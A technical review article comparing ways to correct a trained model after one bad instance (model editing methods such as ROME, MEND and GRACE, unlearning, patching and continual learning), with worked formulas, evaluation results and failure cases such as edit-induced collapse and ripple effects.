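# Correcting a single bad instance: model editing, unlearning, patching and continual learning compared

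## What can be wrong with a single instance, and what can be changed

Model editing, machine unlearning, patching and continual learning are four areas of machine learning research on changing a model after its initial training. All four can help someone who has found a bad instance, which is either an input on which the model's output is wrong or unwanted, or a training record that the model's developers should not have used. However, the areas developed to solve different problems, and a method that works well on one may do little, or do harm, on another, partly because of how a model produces its answers.

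### How training produces an answer

A neural network turns an input, such as a question or an image, into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) puts a leading language-processing model of 2014 at about 100 million parameters and GPT-4, from 2023, at an estimated one trillion. A network stores facts and skills implicitly in its parameters, where they are hard to find and read (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*). It has no single entry for a country's capital that a clerk could overwrite, as they could a row in a database.

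Training sets the parameters by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For a classifier the usual loss on one record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. A probability of 0.9 yields a loss of about 0.11, a probability of 0.1 a loss of about 2.3. The training loss is the average over all training records. To lower it, the training program works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter (the gradient, written ∇L) and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

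θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

A simple model has one parameter, θ, and outputs θx for the input x. If θ is 2, the model outputs 4 for the input 2. If the right output is 6, the squared error loss is 4 and its gradient is 2(θx − 6)x = −8. One gradient step with step size η = 0.05 moves θ to 2.4, which raises the output to 4.8 and reduces the loss to 1.44. But the same step changes the output for the input 5 from 10 to 12. If 10 was right, the step has introduced an error on an input that nobody was checking.

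In a large network this spillover is uneven. For one small step on a record x with label y, Ren derives the approximate change in the log-probabilities that the network gives to the labels of some other input x′:

Δ(x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

The term G is the gap between the current prediction for x and its label, so it is large when the prediction is badly wrong. K measures how similar the two inputs are for this particular network, by comparing how the output for each depends on the parameters. A rescales the effect according to the current prediction for x′. Ren illustrates the formula with handwritten digits, taking one deliberately large step on an image of a 4. The step raised the probability of the label "4" for that image, as intended, but also for an image of a 9, which looks rather like a 4. The predictions for a 0 hardly changed.

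Spillover is also why training is useful. A network trained on enough 4s can read a 4 in unfamiliar handwriting. This is generalisation, which means good performance on new inputs from the same source as the training data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates training, which reduces error on a finite set of records, from learning, which reduces the expected error on everything the records were sampled from. Training usually produces learning, but a network can also fit a record without learning anything that applies to other inputs.

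Fine-tuning is further training of a model after its main training, usually on far fewer records. In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the image classifier CLIP on single tasks, such as telling car models apart, in 2,000 steps of 128 images each. Training a large model of this kind from scratch can take hundreds of thousands of graphics-processor hours.

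Fine-tuning can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums involving the number one until it got them all right, then trained it on 17 sums involving the number two. After a single round of the new sums, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly. Later work has found that the loss varies with the model and the form of training. Ilharco and colleagues found that larger models were easier to improve on a new task without harming their performance on others. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that, in models that handle both images and text, fine-tuning that rewards good outputs causes less forgetting.

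Training a model on even one new text can have side effects. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, wrote 1,320 test passages with the help of a language model and trained models on them one passage at a time, placing the passage in 20 to 40 consecutive small batches of other text. One passage contained the statement that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also gave "vermilion" as the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water. The effect was much weaker for prompts on unrelated themes, such as countries or jobs. It appeared mainly when the model had given the key word a probability below about one in a thousand before training. This threshold held for the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models tested, all from 2024 or earlier. Sun and colleagues could cut the unwanted effect by 50 to 95 per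 cent, for example by discarding the largest parameter changes. Still, the threshold is a problem for correcting models, because a correction is often text to which the model gave a low probability.

### Four cases

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The bad instance here is a wrong answer to one query. A model can't work out birthdays from a pattern, and Kalai and colleagues show that the number of such errors depends on how often each fact occurs in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data occur exactly once, we should expect a model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong straight after its main training.

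The cat case is different because the bad instance is a training record. Triantafillou and colleagues imagine a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A network trained on this record can learn to output "chair" for the photograph, although the same network trained without it would not. The record's memorisation score is the probability of that output when the record is in the training data, minus the probability when it is left out. If 95 per cent of training runs with the record produce "chair" for that photograph, and 1 per cent of runs without it do, the score is 0.94. A related measure, cross-influence, is the same difference calculated for another image, and it shows whether the bad record also disturbs the classification of other cats.

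Developers may have to remove a record even if its label is accurate. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, so someone can withdraw a photograph even if it never caused a wrong output. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) treats such withdrawals separately from attempts to correct a model's behaviour. A withdrawal may require proof that the data no longer influences the model, while a correction can be useful without a formal guarantee.

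Handwritten digits, for example, are a weak domain for CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that sorts images by matching them to written descriptions of the possible classes. Its largest version equalled the accuracy of an established classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, without using the 1.2 million labelled ImageNet pictures that classifier had trained on. Yet Ilharco and colleagues note that on handwritten digits the same model was less accurate than logistic regression on the raw pixels, one of the simplest methods. A user who reports one misread 4 has found one case of this weakness, and the model is likely to misread thousands of other digits too.

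Finally, an answer can go out of date. In January 2026 a presidential decree moved the capital of Equatorial Guinea from Malabo to Ciudad de la Paz, as Africanews' *Equatorial Guinea relocates capital* (2026) reported. A model that had correctly output "Malabo" was now wrong, although the model had not changed and every record behind the answer had been accurate when written. According to Vanguard's *Equatorial Guinea relocates capital over strategic reasons* (2026), the decree gave government bodies one year to move and did not specify whether embassies would follow. Some related facts therefore changed later than the capital or had no settled answer.

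### One wrong answer, four possible causes

The capital example also shows why a wrong output is not enough to determine the right fix. Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Equatorial Guinea in December 2026 and it outputs "Malabo". The simplest explanation is that its training data ended before the decree.

But the data may well have included the decree, and the model may output "Ciudad de la Paz" for most wordings of the question and fail on this one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that could explain this. A model can follow an association that is very frequent in its training text instead of giving the answer that the prompt supports, even when it has the relevant information. The paper's test set therefore combines questions about easily confused scientists with separate probes of the underlying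 facts, which helps show whether a wrong answer comes from missing knowledge or from the wrong association.

The fault may instead lie in a training record. For example, someone may have fine-tuned the model in the summer of 2026 on quiz questions that still gave Malabo as the current capital. Kalai and colleagues list errors in the training data among the ordinary causes of false outputs. Alternatively, the model may handle recent political changes badly in general, and Malabo may be just the mistake that somebody noticed.

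These explanations call for different repairs. If the answer is merely out of date, supplying the new capital may be enough. If a bad quiz record caused the error, overwriting the answer leaves any other effects of that record in place. If the model is weak on recent politics, correcting the capital leaves its other outdated answers unchanged. Simple checks, such as rewording the question or asking about other recent changes, help but do not identify the responsible record. In *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022) note that the records behind a failure are generally unknown beforehand. They split the repair into finding the harmful records and then removing their effect, and they do not address failures that come from sources other than the data.

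When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before it answers, counts letters reliably. Kalai and colleagues attribute the error mainly to the model being poorly suited to the task, partly because language models process text in chunks of several letters. In a case like this there may be no false record to delete, and inserting the right count for one word would not correct the count for others.

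### Four areas and four questions

The most direct remedy for many of these faults is to correct the training data and retrain, but this is often too expensive for large models. A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and write a rule that overrides its output for one input. Mazzia and colleagues observe that such a rule fails when a user rephrases the question or photographs the same object from another angle. Most of the research in the four areas is on methods between these two, which usually make a limited change to the parameters and sometimes add a component beside them.

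Model editing, also known as knowledge editing, changes a trained model so that a given input gets a specified new output while unrelated behaviour stays the same. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) introduced the problem with experiments on image classification and machine translation. Most later work concerns facts in language models.

Machine unlearning removes the influence of training data, or of what a model learnt from them, without retraining from scratch. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the term covers two problems, data deletion and behaviour removal. Data deletion, which they call "untraining", concerns only the specified records. Behaviour removal concerns the whole concept or behaviour that those records exemplify.

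Patching raises a model's average accuracy on a weak task or domain without lowering its accuracy on tasks it already does well. Ilharco and colleagues, who borrowed the word from software development, patch a model by fine-tuning it and then blending its old and new parameters.

Continual learning tries to add new abilities to a model without losing earlier ones, as data arrive over time and change in distribution. Its methods mix old data into the new or limit changes to important parameters. *Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift* (2026) instead uses unlearning to remove the influence of data that no longer fit.

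Terminology varies between papers. Sinitsin and colleagues, for instance, describe "patching" a mistake on a single sample, which is editing in the sense just given. Four questions are a more reliable guide to what a method does than its name.

The information available for making a correction differs from case to case. For the capital, the person making the correction has a question and its new answer. For the cat, they have a record in the training set, and for the digits, perhaps a few thousand labelled images. Someone who complains about the birthday may have only the wrong output, if Kalai prefers not to publish the date.

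Whoever orders the correction has to decide what the model should answer afterwards. Kalai and colleagues count both the true date and "I don't know" as valid answers to the birthday question, but most of the popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The person ordering the correction also has to decide which other inputs should get a different answer, beginning with other wordings of the same question.

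A correction must leave some outputs unchanged. The capital in 2020 was Malabo, for example, and a corrected model should still output that. *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs* (Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues, 2025) treats preserving such historical facts as a separate difficulty. "Unchanged" can mean that every other output stays the same, or only that average accuracy does not fall. A model can meet the weaker condition even when many answers change from right to wrong, if equally many change from wrong to right.

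Judging whether a change succeeded requires choosing a reference model, the often hypothetical model that a successful change is supposed to match. In the cat example, we at least know how to obtain a candidate, by training again without the record. When a fact runs through all the training text, it is much harder to say what the candidate would be like. Liu asks what a language model should output about Joe Biden if it has no trace of his being a politician, and notes that several quite different behaviours would be equally plausible.

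## Editing a model to change one answer

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, describe an editor as a function that takes a trained model f, an input x and the desired output y, where f(x) ≠ y, and returns a new model, f′ = Edit(f, x, y). An ideal edit meets three conditions:

Reliability: f′(x) = y

Generality: f′(z) = y for every other input z in the edit scope

Locality: f′(z) = f(z) for every input z outside the edit scope

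The edit scope is the set of inputs whose outputs should change when the output for x is edited. For an edit to the capital of Equatorial Guinea, the scope includes other wordings of the question but not a question about the capital in 2020. Some edits should also change the answers to different questions, which makes the scope much harder to define.

This definition specifies what the model should output but does not include its training data, so the cause of the error does not affect the edit. Suppose two developers have identical models that output "Malabo", one because the data ended before the decree and the other because of an outdated quiz record. They would supply the same f, x and y, so a given editor would return the same model to both. The reference model for editing is the old model with different answers inside the scope, which may be quite unlike a model trained on better data.

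The desired output y does not have to be true. Researchers often test editors by assigning random labels to images or inserting false facts, because the model is unlikely to output a false fact before the edit. A developer could also choose "I don't know" as y.

Papers define locality differently. Sinitsin and colleagues count the predictions that change. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) measures how far the model's output probabilities move on unrelated inputs. Huang and colleagues require the model to remain accurate on those inputs. An edit that happens to correct an unrelated wrong answer therefore violates locality under Sinitsin and colleagues' measure but not under Huang and colleagues' definition.

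### Gradient steps, and training a model to accept them

Sinitsin and colleagues express the desired change as a constraint on the edited parameters θ̂. For a classifier, the constraint is:

max over y′ of log p(y′ | x, θ̂) − log p(y | x, θ̂) ≤ 0

The left-hand side is the log-probability of the most probable label minus that of the desired one. If a model gives "Malabo" a probability of 0.7 and the desired answer, "Ciudad de la Paz", 0.2, the difference is log 3.5, or about 1.25. It is zero when no other answer is more probable than the desired one. For locality, Sinitsin and colleagues minimise the share of unrelated control inputs whose predicted label changes. They also require an editor to be fast and to use little memory.

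The most obvious way to edit a model is to take gradient steps until it gives the desired answer. Sinitsin and colleagues tried this on an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They made 1,000 separate edits, each assigning a random label to one test image. Plain gradient descent succeeded within ten steps in 98.8 per cent of cases, but a single edit shifted the test error rate by an average of 3.8 percentage points, enough to take it from 6.3 to about 10 per cent. The added errors were mostly on images from the class that the network had assigned to the edited image before the edit. A different update rule, applied to only one part of the network, reduced the average shift to 1.8 points.

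Their own method, Editable Training, prepares a network for edits that nobody has asked for yet. At each training step, the program picks an image and a random label and carries out a trial edit of up to ten gradient steps. It then computes a loss with three parts:

L = L_base + c_edit · L_edit + c_loc · L_loc

L_base is the ordinary training loss. L_edit is positive only if the trial edit has failed, and L_loc measures how far the edit moved the predictions for other inputs. c_edit and c_loc are the weights on L_edit and L_loc. Each step of the trial edit is a differentiable function of the parameters, so we can compute how to change the starting parameters to improve the edit.

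On CIFAR-10 this cut the average shift to 0.86 points, with almost no change in the error rate before editing. Weighting locality more heavily cut the shift to 0.65 points but raised that error rate to 7.2 per cent. Training took about two and a half times as long as usual.

Sinitsin and colleagues also tested more realistic edits, correcting a network's label for each of 1,000 photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. An ordinary pre-trained network lost 4.5 points of ImageNet accuracy per edit, while the best version with Editable Training lost 0.15. To test whether the edits generalized, they found the test image most similar to each photograph. The edited network gave that image the new label in about 86 per cent of trials. They chose these images by similarity alone, so the figure may include some whose labels should not have changed.

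### A learned editor

Editable Training must happen before anyone finds the mistake, and it alters the model even if no edit follows. It also needs so much memory that Mitchell and colleagues could not run it on their largest models. They instead left the model unchanged and trained small separate networks, called MEND, to turn an ordinary gradient into a better edit.

This is practical because the gradient has a simple structure. Let u be the vector that enters a layer and δ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For one token (a word or part of a word), the gradient for the layer's weight matrix W is then the product δuᵀ. A matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 100 million entries, but u and δ together contain only 20,000 numbers. MEND maps them to new vectors ũ and δ̃, and the edited matrix is:

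W̃ = W − α δ̃ũᵀ

The scalar α is a learned step size, and for a longer text the editor adds up the products for all tokens. MEND begins as the identity function, so its first edits are ordinary gradient steps. During training, the program repeatedly makes an edit, then checks how probable the new answer is for a reworded question and how much the output changes for a random unrelated input. MEND therefore learns generality and locality, but it needs a collection of example edits, and a developer has to train a new editor for each model.

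Mitchell and colleagues measured edit success as accuracy across the edited input and its rewordings. On GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model from 2021, MEND scored 88 per cent and ordinary fine-tuning 80 per cent. MEND also raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, less than fine-tuning did (0.03 against 0.13). On the largest model they tested, the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL, the two methods scored nearly the same, with 89 per cent for MEND and 87 per cent for fine-tuning.

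An edit can spread too far. In one example, researchers changed a small T5 model's answer for the president of Mexico to Andrés Manuel López Obrador, and the model then also gave his name when asked for the vice president.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, on 1,000 statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle". Adding noise to the representation of the subject, here the Space Needle, lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored the network's internal states one at a time. Restoring the state in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points.

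Most of this effect came from the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately using two weight matrices. This kind of tracing locates a computation in the network but does not identify the training records that produced it.

Their editing method, ROME, treats the second matrix of one such block as a memory. The matrix W receives a vector k, the key, which represents the subject, and returns a vector v, the value, which carries information about it. Let the columns of K be the keys already in use and the columns of V their values. To insert a new pair (k*, v*) with as little disturbance as possible, ROME solves:

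minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk* = v*

The derivation is short. Since W already fits the stored pairs as well as a matrix can, changing it by D adds an error equal to the squared size of DK, which is the total shift in the values returned for stored keys. Minimising this shift subject to Dk* = v* − Wk* gives D = λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ and λ is a vector. The constraint then fixes λ, and the result is:

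Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

To see the effect of C⁻¹, suppose a memory holds one hundred copies of the key (1, 0) and one copy of the key (0, 1), and returns a single number for each. For a new key (1, 1), it returns a number that is 1 too low. Adding 0.5 to both weights would fix that but would also shift the value for every stored key by 0.5. The formula instead adds about 0.01 to the first weight and 0.99 to the second, so the values for the hundred common keys barely change, while the value for the rare key rises by almost 1. ROME therefore protects stored information only on average, and it protects common keys best.

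Nobody has a list of a model's stored keys, so ROME estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text. It computes k* by placing the subject's name after a set of random short phrases and averaging the resulting keys. A gradient search then finds a value v* that makes the model output the new answer without changing how it completes "[subject] is a". A ROME edit takes about four seconds on GPT-J, according to *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). That paper introduced MEMIT, which extends ROME by spreading many edits over several layers.

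Meng and colleagues also built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts for testing editors. Its locality test uses neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is still right. This is stricter than using random unrelated facts, which an edit seldom disturbs. On 7,500 of these edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME and plain fine-tuning both succeeded essentially every time on the original wording. ROME also succeeded on 96 per cent of rewordings and kept the right answer for 75 per cent of neighbours, compared with 78 per cent before any edit. The corresponding figures were 88 and 40 per cent for fine-tuning, and 65 and 38 per cent for MEND.

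These scores are lenient because they count an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would output something else. ROME also edits a fact in only one direction. If an edit changes what the model outputs after "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", the reverse statement, which starts from the Space Needle, needs a separate edit. Meng and colleagues intended ROME mainly as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to maintain them.

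### Leaving the old weights alone

Another way to protect a model's other answers is to add something to the network and leave all of its existing weights unchanged. The Transformer-Patcher method of Huang and colleagues adds one neuron to the last feed-forward block for each mistake. If q is the vector entering the block, its new output is:

FFN′(q) = FFN(q) + a · v, where a = Act(q · k + b)

The key k and the number b determine when the neuron responds, and the value v determines what it adds. Act is the network's activation function. If it is ReLU, a common choice that turns negative numbers into zero, the output stays exactly the same for any input where q · k + b is negative.

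Training aims to make the neuron respond to the mistaken input, produce the right answer when it does, and stay inactive for a stored sample of vectors from other inputs. The output is guaranteed to stay the same only for inputs that leave the neuron inactive, and the training program checks for inactivity on the sample. Because the neuron is in the last block, no later block can cancel its effect.

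Transformer-Patcher adds one neuron for each wrong token in generated text, so correcting a long answer may require several. Huang and colleagues tested the method on real mistakes by BART-base, a small question-answering model, and the model gave the desired answer 99.9 per cent of the time immediately after an edit.

GRACE, the method in *Aging with GRACE* (2022), adds a lookup table, called a codebook, to one layer of the network. The codebook starts empty. Each entry has a key, a learned value, and a radius. The key is the vector produced at that layer by an input the model got wrong. When a new input arrives, GRACE finds the key closest to the input's vector at that layer. If the vector is within that key's radius, the layer passes on the stored value, and otherwise it works as before. If a new mistake falls within the radius of an entry that has a different answer, GRACE shrinks that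 radius and adds a new entry.

GRACE explicitly defines the scope of an edit as a ball around a point in the network's representation space. Unlike a rule that overrides the output for one exact question, it can cover a rewording, but only if the network represents both versions by nearby vectors. A larger radius covers more rewordings but also more unrelated questions, and the inputs that should change may not form a ball.

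### Repairs with a proof

None of these methods can prove that an edit is impossible. If gradient descent fails, a different step size might have worked. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) presents an algorithm that either finds the smallest suitable change to a chosen layer or proves that there is none.

Repair is difficult because changing a weight in a network changes the size of the signals and can also change which neurons are active, so the output may bend suddenly as the weight changes. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these effects by making two copies of the network. The first copy determines which neurons are active and never changes. The second computes the output with those same neurons active, and the repair changes one layer of this second copy. For any fixed input, the output is then a linear function of the changes to that layer.

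Their worked example is a tiny network that outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The repair has to bring the outputs into the ranges −1 to −0.8 and −0.2 to 0. If Δ₂, Δ₃ and Δ₄ are changes to three of the weights in the first layer, the requirements are:

−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0

Standard software can efficiently find the smallest changes that satisfy such inequalities, because the problem is a linear program when size is measured as the sum of the absolute changes. Here the answer is Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ ≈ 1.13 and Δ₄ = 0, which gives outputs of exactly −0.8 and −0.2. If the inequalities contradict each other, the solver reports that no change to the chosen layer of the two-copy network will work, though a change to another layer might.

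The proof covers only the inputs the developer lists, which can include inputs whose answers must stay the same as well as inputs to correct. A small change to the weights tends to cause a small change in behaviour, but it can still alter the answer for an unlisted input close to a boundary between two classes.

Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore measured the side effects. They repaired an image classifier with 727,626 parameters on 752 difficult photographs, of which it had classified 18.6 per cent correctly. The algorithm found a repair in seven of the ten layers, proved that none existed in two, and ran out of time on the last. After the repair to the best layer, the classifier got all 752 photographs right, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning also got all 752 right, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 13 to 15 points.

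For networks made of straight-line pieces, such as those using ReLU, the proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a digit classifier so that it was provably correct for every image on 100 lines, each running from a clear digit to the same digit in fog. On other foggy digits, accuracy rose by 43 or 46 points, depending on the layer repaired, while accuracy on clear digits fell by 2.4 or 5.9 points. Fine-tuning with well-chosen settings raised accuracy on the foggy digits by 60 points and lowered it on clear ones by 3.2, but with other settings it lowered accuracy on clear digits by 31 points.

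### When one edit damages the whole model

An edit can pass the usual tests and still ruin a model. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied ROME to the facts in CounterFact one at a time, starting from the original model each time, and measured perplexity after each edit. Perplexity rose above 1,000, which they counted as a collapse, after 77 edits to GPT-2 XL, 85 to GPT-J and 21 to the 2023 model Llama-2-7b. These were at most 0.4 per cent of the edits to each model, but they damaged it almost completely.

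The worst edit to GPT-J raised its perplexity from 50 to more than 184,000. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, accuracy fell from 75 to 52 per cent, close to what guessing would score. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 61 per cent to zero.

Locality scores had not revealed the problem. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the maker of a software product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. It got a perfect locality score, but perplexity rose from 68 to 6,275. Another edit changed Vanderbilt University's location from Nashville to Toronto. It scored zero for locality but left perplexity and PIQA accuracy almost unchanged. A locality test checks only a few short answers per edit, and averaging over thousands of edits hides the few dozen that badly damage the model. Yang and colleagues propose measuring perplexity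 on a small set of ordinary sentences after every edit, because running full benchmarks each time would take too long.

*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, traces most of the collapses to an inconsistency in ROME's code. The formula needs the same key k* throughout. In most places the code used the key averaged over random opening phrases, but one of the two keys in the denominator was for the subject's name with nothing before it. In the small example above, replacing one (1, 1) in the denominator with (1, 0) reduces the denominator from 1.01 to 0.01, so the change to the second weight becomes 100 instead of 0.99.

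For most facts the two keys are similar and the inconsistency does little harm. The keys differ greatly when the subject is a single token at the very start of the prompt, because GPT-2 XL and GPT-J represent the first token unusually. In GPT-2 XL, the average denominator was 9.6 for normal edits and 0.04 for edits that caused a collapse. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) reports the same sudden failures, which it calls disabling edits, and provides new code. The 21 collapses in Llama-2-7b instead involve subjects that end in a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr.", and their cause is still unclear.

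Correcting the code to use the averaged key everywhere prevented the collapses, including those in Llama-2-7b, but most of the affected edits then failed. In GPT-2 XL, only 5 per cent produced the new answer, because the question still began with the subject and so produced the unusual key. Putting a random phrase before the question at test time raised the success rate to 100 per cent, but only 17 per cent of rewordings worked.

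### How far the scores fall in realistic use

By 2024 many editing methods had near-perfect scores for reliability. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether edited models would answer questions correctly in ordinary use. They assembled 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and edited each model only on the questions it had got wrong. They used a version of ROME without the inconsistent keys, so the collapses just described do not explain their results.

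The table gives the percentage of successful single edits to Llama-2-7b-chat. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and WISE stores edits in an added memory.

| Method | Earlier way of testing | Realistic test | Realistic test, reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 61.1 | 56.0 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 | 32.8 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 41.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 45.0 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 | 8.7 |
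| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 | 12.2 |

The average in the realistic test is 38.5 per cent. The new questions were not the main reason it was so low. Yang and colleagues also applied both ways of testing to older benchmarks and two further models, and average reliability was again much lower in the realistic test. It fell from 96 to 44 per cent on zsRE, a standard set of factual questions, and from 97 to 56 per cent on CounterFact.

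Much of the difference comes from a practice called teacher forcing. A language model normally produces an answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Under teacher forcing, the tester feeds in the correct earlier tokens at every step, even if the model would have produced others. If the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model would have begun with "Albert", the tester still supplies "Wilhelm" and checks whether "Conrad" comes next. The earlier tests also gave credit for each matching token and ignored any output beyond the length of the right answer.

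Yang and colleagues changed these features one at a time, using Llama-3-8b, a model from 2024. Letting the model continue until it stopped by itself had the largest effect. When ROME-edited models were given only the question, 95 per cent of their answers were correct if cut at the right length, and 48 per cent if not. For fine-tuning, the figure fell from 100 to 20 per cent without the cut. Some models kept repeating the right name, and others added false statements. One gave the intended answer, "April 1st", then added that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd".

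The 38.5 per cent figure understates the share of edits that changed the stored answer, because in some of the failures the model gave the new answer and then added something false. A developer could partly hide these failures by cutting off the output, but users would still see them in a normal chat, and a false addition to a right answer may mislead them as much as the original mistake.

GRACE failed for a different reason. Adding a general instruction before the question cut its score from 99.8 to 41 per cent even under teacher forcing, and to under 4 per cent when the model generated its own answer. The instruction probably moved the internal vector outside the radius of the stored key, so the edit had no effect. This would also explain why GRACE did better on reworded questions than on the originals in the table. Yang and colleagues chose originals that the unedited model got wrong,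 but it may have got some of the rewordings right without the edit.

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most eight billion parameters, so the exact scores may not carry over to current models. But the criticism of the tests has influenced newer work. *CrispEdit* (2026) evaluates its edits with the realistic protocol, on the grounds that teacher forcing leaks the content and length of the right answer.

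An edited model may also repeat a new answer without using it consistently. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tests this by combining a question and its new answer into a statement and asking the edited model whether the statement is true. It concludes from experiments that include Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that current methods are too aggressive and promote the new answer largely regardless of the input's meaning. An edited model might then answer "Ciudad de la Paz" when asked for the capital of Equatorial Guinea, yet misjudge whether a statement about the capital is true.

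## How far a single correction should reach

The definition of editing takes the edit scope as given, but people who report a wrong answer seldom specify one. The scope can't be inferred from the corrected example alone, because many functions give the right output for that example and differ on other inputs. An editing method still has to return a single model, so its built-in biases, such as a bias toward small parameter changes, determine how far the correction reaches.

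### What one example leaves open

Many functions fit a single correction. If 20 questions are related to the corrected answer, and each should either get a new answer or keep its old one, there are 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, all compatible with the correction. Most are absurd, since moving a country's capital does not change the length of its rivers. But to rule those out, a developer needs knowledge about capitals and rivers that the example does not contain.

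A request may contain more than the example, because developers can add to it. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines an update request as an item to change plus an optional scope. It also defines two sets of test inputs, one where the output should change and one where it should stay the same.

The usual addition is a few paraphrases, as in MEND's training. These help the correction carry over to other wordings but don't specify what follows from the corrected fact. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) made a long series of edits to Llama-3.1-8B with a method designed to generalise more widely. Afterwards the model answered 80 per cent of reworded questions correctly, but only 18 per cent of questions that combined an edited fact with other facts. With AlphaEdit, a later method in the same family as ROME, the figures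 were 51 and 8 per cent.

A stated rule can further narrow which existing facts a correction should change. "Prince's sibling is Nicholas" and "Equatorial Guinea's capital is Ciudad de la Paz" have the same form, but a new capital replaces the old one, while a new sibling is added to the others. *TANSAR* (2026) describes a test of such rules on an artificial memory of about 3,000 facts. The experimenters edited 450 of them and left the outdated versions in storage. Contradictions appeared in 0.5 per cent of answers when each edit came with a rule that withdrew the old fact, and in 25.1 per cent without the rules.

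Extra information can greatly narrow the scope of a correction, and the method's built-in biases affect whatever remains open. ROME, for example, preserves outputs for common keys by allowing larger changes for rare ones. This tradeoff comes from its formula, not from the request.

*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted side effects mainly to correlations in a model's internal representations, which can differ from the connections people would draw.

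### A new head of state

Suppose a country gets a new head of state and a developer edits the model's answer to match. The correct answer to "Who is the head of state's spouse?" also changes, but the country's population stays the same.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines the ripple effect of an edit as all the other facts that a model must add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, contains thousands of edits and covers facts up to two steps away from each one. The tests come from Wikidata, a public database, and from handwritten rules about how one relation depends on another. For example, changing a person's mother also changes their siblings.

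Cohen and colleagues counted an edit only if the model gave the new answer when asked directly. They also left out test questions that relied on facts the model had not known before the edit. Neither failed edits nor missing knowledge can therefore explain the low scores. The table adapts four of their six tests to a head of state and gives the average percentage of right answers for GPT-2 XL.

| What the test checks | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
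|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that follow logically | The office that the new leader holds | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Facts about the new answer | The spouse of the country's head of state | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| The new answer, reached from elsewhere | The head of state of the country where a certain city lies | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Facts that should stay the same | The country's continent | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

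The requests for all three methods came from the same pool, yet MEND did best on logical consequences and worst on questions that chain two facts together. This supports the claim that the method partly determines the scope. The last row shows that the edits also reached too far, changing many facts that should have stayed the same.

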